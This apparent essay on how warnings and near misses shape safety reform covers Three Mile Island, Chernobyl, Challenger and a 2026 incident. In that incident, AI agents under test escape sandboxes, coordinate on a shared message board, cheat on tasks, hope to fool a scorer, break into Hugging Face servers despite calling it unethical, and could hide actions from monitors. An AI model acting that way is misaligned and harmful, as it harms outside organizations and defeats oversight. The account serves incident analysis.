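At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, water carried heat away from the uranium fuel in the reactor's core. High pressure kept this water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, controlled the pressure and had a relief valve at the top.

On 28 March 1979 the pressure rose and the valve opened, as it should have. Then it failed to close, and the reactor's cooling water began to leak out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that a control room light had misled the operators. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

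Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer, which was misleadingly high because the leak was at the top of that tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, which pushed more water up into the pressurizer while the core was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods, and parts of the fuel may have exceeded 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

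The control room made the mistake harder to notice. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

Almost none of the dangerous radioactive iodine escaped. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a measure of radioactivity) were released, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure. Even so, the newsletter The Option Space reports that about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

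The fear was out of proportion to the radiation released, but the accident showed the public that a faulty valve and a misunderstood gauge could ruin a reactor core. The industry had assured people that this kind of accident could not happen. The plant did contain nearly all of the iodine, which a supporter of nuclear power could reasonably count as a success for the design.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

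A very similar accident had begun 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, and the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators cut back the emergency water, as those at Three Mile Island later did. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. There were no serious consequences.

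In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan defends the Three Mile Island crew. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse when its crew made the same mistake, so he has a personal interest in this argument, but it is a good one. When crews at two plants make the same mistake, their training is a more likely explanation than carelessness. The Kemeny Commission also found the training deficient, though it held the operators responsible for some improper decisions.

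Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what their operators should do if the same thing happened there. Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company give its customers this guidance. According to Devanney's blog post *A Little Background*, the training department turned him down, and one of its staff replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. Dunn probably wrote the warning, quoted by the Kemeny Commission, that at full power fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable".

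Others had noticed the problem too. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analyzed the misleading water level and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Again, nobody passed it on to the plants.

Davis-Besse was both a near miss and a precursor, and attribution was not the problem. Unlike United Airlines in 1974, Babcock & Wilcox could easily have written to everyone who needed the warning, because it knew which utilities owned its reactors. By July 1979 newspapers were reporting that such a letter might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, according to NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

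The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which seemed more frightening than a stuck valve. Yet a 1974 government study of reactor risks had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. The Kemeny Commission said that, based on the study's figures, American plants had already operated long enough that people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island. Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations and reported in GAO's *Three Mile Island* that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

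### Reform without deaths

Three Mile Island led to major reforms even though it killed nobody. Samuel Walker, in his history *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had existed since 1975 and was already tightening its rules. It could therefore change its requirements for operator training, emergency planning and control rooms without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

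In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, the industry formed its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, funded by plant owners. The institute not only set operating standards but also inspected plants and compared their performance, so managers of badly run plants faced criticism from others in the industry. Owners had strong reasons to cooperate. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the reactor could be repaired, and Three Mile Island had damaged the reputation of every other plant.

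These reforms are hard to grade because the five-grade scale is based on a fall in harm, and there had been no measurable harm to reduce. A better test would be whether stuck valves and misread gauges became less common, or whether crews handled them better. The reforms also needed continuing support. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes stricter enforcement after 1979, followed by resistance from a Republican Congress in the 1990s.

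### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts also cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths. The Soviet government said nothing at first. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it.

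Within five months governments had agreed on two conventions, one on warning other countries quickly about a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country that has one. The Option Space credits the speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could call governments together and had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The Soviet Union was already a member. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even with a procedure designed to be fast.

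The conventions also required relatively little. Promising to warn neighboring countries costs much less than rebuilding reactors, and after Chernobyl it was hard to defend keeping quiet. Governments had the same agency to work through after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, but they agreed only on a nonbinding plan. Plant operators responded to Chernobyl separately by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which copied many of the American institute's methods.

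### Did Three Mile Island stop reactor building?

The U.S. government issued no new construction permits for nuclear plants after 1979, and The Option Space reports that it approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. This timing seems to support the common belief that Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

But the decline had started well before the accident. In their 2011 blog post *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman compared the dates on which utilities started, finished and canceled their reactors. About 40 percent of the cancellations came before 1979. New orders had almost stopped by then, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

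The main reason was probably that people needed less new electricity than utilities had planned for. Until the early 1970s, demand had grown by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double every ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3 percent, at which doubling takes about 23 years. Utilities normally aimed to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and in 1984 they still had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates also peaked near 20 percent at about the time of the accident, which badly hurt companies that were borrowing to build reactors over many years. Builders had also started work on some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

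The other 60 percent of cancellations came in 1979 or later, and the accident may well have ended some projects that were already in trouble. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed reactors under construction. They also admit that we will probably never know how much of the decline the accident caused, so their view that other causes mattered more is a judgment. But utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1978, before the accident. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

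### The argument that the rules cost lives

Critics argue that the response to Three Mile Island killed far more people than the accident did. Stricter rules made reactors more expensive, so utilities burned more coal and other fossil fuels, whose air pollution kills people every year. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if nuclear power had displaced fossil fuels. They start from a plan for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and argue that the accident turned the public against it.

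The critics are right to count these deaths. A death from lung disease downwind of a coal plant matters as much as a death from radiation, even though it makes no headlines. Even if the new rules caused only one in twenty of the 2.3 million deaths, the total would be 115,000, more than 12 times the World Health Organization's estimate for Chernobyl.

However, there is no good evidence for one in twenty or any other share. The estimate is for a country that replaced fossil fuels with nuclear power, and the United States was not on course to do that in 1978. Utilities had so much spare capacity that some would have canceled their reactors whatever the rules were. Still, a finished reactor could have saved lives by letting a utility run its old coal plants less. The estimate also includes the effects of the accident as a whole, including the loss of public support, and the accident would have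 frightened people even if the NRC had changed nothing.

Some of the extra cost was also the real cost of running reactors safely. Koomey and Hultman say that regulators may have gone too far in places, but that some tightening was clearly justified after the accident. They cite Mark Cooper of Vermont Law School, who suggested that part of the cost came from finally enforcing existing rules. In a longer paper, *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper describes a conflict between safety and cost that predates the rules of 1979 and runs throughout the industry's history.

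Safety rules may even have kept some nuclear plants open. Italy closed all of its plants after Chernobyl. AI Impacts cites an estimate of 130 extra cancer deaths from Fukushima, after which Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its own permanently. A second American meltdown might have shut down the country's remaining reactors too. Although critics have a strong case that the United States should have feared coal more and nuclear power less, their case for leaving its reactors unchanged after Three Mile Island is much weaker.

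## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was the most serious AI accident of the year, but like the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, it killed nobody. By early December, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, the heads of six companies had signed a voluntary accord, and California had sued OpenAI, but Congress had not passed a safety law.

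### The weeks before the attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The company intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the trouble began in May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On 12 May one agent left a note in a storage service that many agents shared, asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time.

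On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the storage service crashed it, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but a day later the agents had a new message board.

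These events were precursors in the strict sense because they had the same cause as the later attack and came only weeks before it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May. Babcock & Wilcox had the same problem after Davis-Besse, when its engineers understood the danger but the company never told the plants. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In another July post, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, while a new one often kept trying, sometimes looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

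### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

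Most of these agents were stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they wrote that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, and they hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

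Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

The outside report has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text. They used AI agents to help sort the records, which were missing some activity, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes. The figures are therefore estimates. Their work did not cover the warning signs of May and June, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

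The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The direct harm was therefore modest, but agents with that much control could have done far more damage if that had been their aim.

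Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarms led it to investigate on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The two companies compared findings the next day, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

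People still disagree about what caused the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blame a badly built test environment, but argues that this misses the point because an AI had gone rogue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the "rogue" AI story as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI ran its tests.

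These explanations are compatible, since either a better sandbox or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the break-ins. But which explanation people emphasize affects who has to change. In early aviation, blaming the pilot protected the manufacturer, and California seems to worry that blaming the machine could now protect the company that made it.

### Other incidents

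The Hugging Face attack was the worst of many incidents. In June, agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance program. California alleges that OpenAI's agents entered, without permission, government databases that held sensitive health information. The state also lists as targets the software library RubyGems, Australian government websites, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Unauthorized access to health records is a harm in itself, but the allegation doesn't establish how many records the agents read, if any.

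Counts of the incidents vary by source and by what is being counted. California says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither figure counts successful break-ins, and no court has tested California's claims.

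Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

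Companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after outsiders had found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published new disclosure rules and promised to lean toward disclosing incidents even when it wasn't sure they mattered.

### Pauses and releases

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all work on the research model that had led the attack. It had never intended to release that model. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs were still on hold, but smaller ones continued, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI restarted the largest on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

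The attack was one reason for this pause. Another was that Astra, the company's next major model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical", according to the company's own findings. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document for both reasons.

On 26 August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Eight days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

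On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes, but that the run went on for another two hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

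OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The company now trains these models without a live internet connection, using stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Before restarting, it set teams of agents to attack its defenses. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

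METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. They had not checked OpenAI's repairs, which matters because the September escape came only a month after OpenAI announced stronger security.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger concession because OpenAI gave up a planned product, but the company kept releasing others. By November it had given some customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

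### Which government measures were responses?

Several measures that look like responses to the attack had started before anyone outside the companies knew about it. Illinois enacted a law on AI audits on 6 July, days before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the major AI companies, but Axios reports that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its role.

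Congress had also started earlier, on 4 June, when members of the House published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. On 23 July two of the draft's backers, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a separate bill on audits and public reporting, drawn from the June draft.

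The table separates these measures from the ones that followed. "Before" means before Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, except in the FTC entry, where it means before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Begun before or after | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Draft Great American AI Act | Before | Binding if passed |
| 6 July | Illinois audit law | Before | Binding |
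| By 21 July | FTC investigation | Before, according to Axios | No order yet |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stops the test and its research model | After | Voluntary |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced | Before, as part of the June draft | Binding if passed |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | After | Binding if passed |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a partial two-week pause | After | Voluntary |
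| September | California's new AI laws | Probably before | Binding |
| September | California opens an investigation and issues a subpoena | After | Binding demand for information |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI's second pause | After | Voluntary |
| 25 September | US-China channel for AI incidents | After | Voluntary |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | After | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House accord | After | Voluntary |
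| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | After | Binding if the state wins an order |

California's laws count as "probably before" because bills there normally have to be introduced by February, although legislators can rewrite them later. If that timing is right, every binding rule on AI developers in the table was already in progress before the attack became public. The later measures are voluntary, pending or meant to find out what happened.

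The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely tied to the attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests they had drafted at least some of it beforehand. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

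Yet the bill might not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, and an unreleased model led it. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, but it was in the same test. The bill also covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model might be exempt when people know least about it. Congress could still fix these gaps, but if it doesn't, the bill would resemble the steamboat law of 1838, which was a quick response that missed the cause.

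### Accords, inquiries and a lawsuit

On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The inspection body the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island was also voluntary, but its inspectors visited the plants. The accord's value will depend on whether its auditors get similar access and whether anyone outside the companies sees their findings.

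Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The channel requires little of either government, like the early-warning convention adopted after Chernobyl, but it could still help if an agent from one country broke into systems in the other.

Industry employees added to the pressure by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A Senate inquiry began in September, and Australia opened its own.

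California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation the same month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organizations affected. It also said that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. Every major AI company does seem to have identified the problem, but that doesn't address the charge that OpenAI ran its own tests carelessly.

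The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a different way of counting could produce a much larger figure. The state is also asking for an order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, which is more important because a judge could enforce it.

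OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safety to car safety. They wrote that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws had made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). As the newspaper summarizes it, the comparison is fair but leaves out the part of that history most relevant to OpenAI, the 1966 law that set binding standards for carmakers.

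### Congress and public opinion by December

In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December, Congress had not agreed on any federal safety rule. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

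Democrats won both houses in November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer bill before they lost their majority on 3 January. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would leave stricter state laws in force and require more incident reporting. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus that planned to study AI accidents as they happened.

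Congress was close to acting on a different AI problem. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defense bill. Those measures had been in the works for months. They concern who may buy advanced chips, not how American companies test their models.

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A single poll taken after the attack can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But data centers also raise worries about electricity bills, so this result doesn't measure fear of runaway agents.

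The people closest to the attack disagree about what it means. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it a major warning shot. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was "close to zero". His company was the victim, so he had no obvious reason to play down the break-in, but it also distributes AI models, which gives it a reason to play down the larger danger.

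### A fast response or an unchanged pace?

The response was fast compared with the earlier cases. OpenAI began shutting down the test on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the Blériot company took two years to strengthen a wing that had killed two well-known pilots. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is too early to say that Congress has failed to act. By early December it had had about four and a half months, and it took eight and a half to pass the 1938 drug law after the elixir deaths.

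The other reading is that the attack changed how OpenAI contains its models much more than how fast it develops them. The evidence so far favors this reading, since both pauses ended within weeks, GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and no new binding rule limits what a company may train. Defenders of the companies could reply that better containment was the right remedy for an escape, and that slowing down for its own sake would have prevented nothing. That reply reasonably addresses the direct warning that agents under test can break into other people's computers, but it is less convincing to anyone who thinks models are improving faster than companies can learn to contain them. The September escape gives that worry some support.

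On the five-grade scale, OpenAI's offline training counts as a private repair, and the accord counts as a voluntary standard at most. The Illinois law doesn't raise the grade because it came before the attack.

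## Why some warnings were ignored and others were not

OpenAI changed how it trained its models within three months of the Hugging Face attack, while Americans waited decades for effective rules on steamboats and cars. The table below compares all the cases. Times start at the first known deaths or, if nobody died, at the accident. For cars, they start at the protests of the early 1920s.

| Case | Deaths | Victims | Agreement on the cause | Remedy ready | Who wanted a rule | Time to a binding rule | Grade |
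|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1816–52 | About 2,300 in 1831–52 | Passengers and crew | Partial, by 1836 | Partly, by 1824 | Two presidents; later, western owners | 22 years (weak), 36 years (strong) | Weak law, then effective law |
| Early airplanes, 1908–14 | About 1,000 worldwide | Mostly pilots | Seldom | For some faults | Almost nobody | 18 years in the US | Private repair |
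| Air mail, 1918–27 | 43 | Pilots and mechanics | Varied by crash | Partly | Hoover and the aviation industry | 7 years | Private repair |
| Lead in factories, 1923–25 | 11 to 19 | Workers | Yes | Yes | Some cities and states | 14 months, mostly temporary | Private repair |
| Lead in exhaust, 1923–96 | Unknown | The public, especially children | Not until the 1970s | Yes, at a higher price | A few scientists; later, the EPA | About 50 years | Voluntary standard, then effective law |
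| Cars, to 1966 | 50,894 in 1966 alone | Pedestrians and people in cars | Disputed | By the 1950s | Researchers and some senators | More than 40 years | Effective law |
| Army air mail, 1934 | 13 | Airmen under orders | Yes | Yes | Airlines and Roosevelt's opponents | None; the President stopped the flights in about 3 weeks | Private repair |
| Senator Cutting's crash, 1935 | 5 | Passengers and crew | Disputed | Partly | Airlines | 3 years | Binding law, effect unclear |
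| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 | Patients | Yes, within days | Yes | The FDA | 8 months | Effective law |
| DC-10 cargo door, 1972–74 | 346 | Passengers and crew | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Accident investigators | About 2 years | Voluntary standard, then a binding order |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | Nobody | Yes | Yes | The regulator and plant owners | Existing law was enough | Major reform, hard to grade |
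| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 in three months | Mostly plant workers and firefighters | Yes | Yes | European governments | 5 months | Binding treaties with modest duties |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Passengers and crew | On the main fault, within days | In preparation | Foreign regulators | 9 days (weak), 4½ months (grounding) | Weak law, then a grounding |
| AI agents, 2026 | 0 | Nobody | Disputed | Partly | Some legislators and California | None by early December | Private repair and a voluntary accord |

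The number of deaths is a poor predictor of the response. In 1937 cars killed about 104 Americans a day, nearly as many as Elixir Sulfanilamide killed in total. Congress passed a drug law within nine months of the elixir deaths but took another 28 years to pass a car safety law. The Three Mile Island accident led to changes across the nuclear power industry even though it killed nobody.

Agreement on the cause fits the cases better. Wherever officials took strong action within a year, they had reached early agreement on at least the main fault. The Option Space contrasts Chernobyl, where the fallout was traced to one reactor, with COVID-19, whose origin governments still dispute. The pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and nobody has direct authority to enforce it. But agreement wasn't enough by itself. Investigators understood the fault in the DC-10's door within weeks,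 yet the FAA still left the repair to voluntary bulletins.

The best explanation seems to be how much a rule would burden the people who could block it. Patients could take sulfanilamide as a tablet, and governments give up little by promising to warn neighboring countries about a nuclear accident. In several of the slow cases, the law came after part of the industry had decided it wanted one: western steamboat owners by 1852, aircraft companies by 1926, and carmakers who needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters. The 1966 car law is the main exception, and it followed a scandal that had badly weakened General Motors in Congress.

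Fourteen cases can't prove any of this. They are famous cases, not a random sample, and the table has so many columns that several explanations will fit. Some entries also depend on hindsight, because anyone who knows that a law passed will look for a remedy that was already available. Causation also runs in both directions, since airlines wanted regulation partly because crashes frightened their customers. Researchers have tested some of these explanations on better data, though usually in areas not closely related to safety law.

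### Risks that people choose

Most of the people who died in early airplanes had chosen to fly. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He assumed that accident records show the risks a society has accepted in exchange for benefits, so he plotted the death rates of various activities against estimates of what each was worth in dollars. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought the acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

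Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got quite different results. For voluntary activities, acceptable risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. The two lines crossed, so no single ratio could describe the difference between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks.

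The involuntary line was especially weak because it had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not estimated any benefit for natural hazards, so that point could have gone anywhere along the benefit axis. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. They still thought people accept more risk when they have some control over it, but they didn't think anyone could measure the difference this way.

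A more basic problem with inferring acceptance from death records is that people can live with a risk without knowing about it. Nearly all American gasoline eventually contained lead. The drivers had never heard of the harm, and the children who breathed the exhaust had made no decision, yet Starr's method would treat the use of leaded gasoline as a public decision that the benefit was worth the harm.

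The cases support a modest version of Starr's idea. The deaths of volunteer air mail pilots in 1920 caused much less anger than those of soldiers under orders in 1934. But whether the victims chose the risk explains public anger better than it explains which laws were passed. The children killed by cars in the 1920s had not chosen the risk, and their deaths led to monuments, petitions and parades but not to a federal rule on how to build a car.

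### Near misses that look like successes

People often find a near miss comforting, though it ought to be the best kind of warning because it does so little harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each rater read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. Raters scored the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

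A second set of experiments tested whether this affects what people do next. Students ran a simulated Mars rover, received estimates of likely damage to its wheels and earned payoffs that depended on the results. In one experiment everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

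Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the students were reasoning well, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small. They found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily having changed their estimate of the odds, which is hard to defend as reasoning. However, the students were playing a game and were not risking anyone's life.

How people respond to a warning depends greatly on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this using examples that included hurricanes and oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says the researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable"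 near misses, and that hardly anyone except safety professionals routinely sees near misses the second way. The DC-10's safe landing after it lost its door in 1972 could be seen either way, because the captain had prepared by studying how to fly with damaged controls, but the cabin floor was lightly loaded by luck.

False alarms don't always make people complacent, though. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study from the 1996 hurricane season. After Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, researchers studied whether people there would ignore warnings about Hurricane Fran. They found no such "cry wolf" effect.

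### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two solid-fuel boosters. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but from 1981 onward engineers found scorched and eroded rings on boosters recovered from successful flights.

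Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance". In her account, engineers analyzed the damage each time, ran tests and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and managers approved the next flight through the normal procedures. Damage that would have stopped the program in 1981 had become familiar and acceptable by 1985. She argues that nobody at NASA simply ignored the damage, and that the managers were following their organization's rules, not knowingly gambling with the crew.

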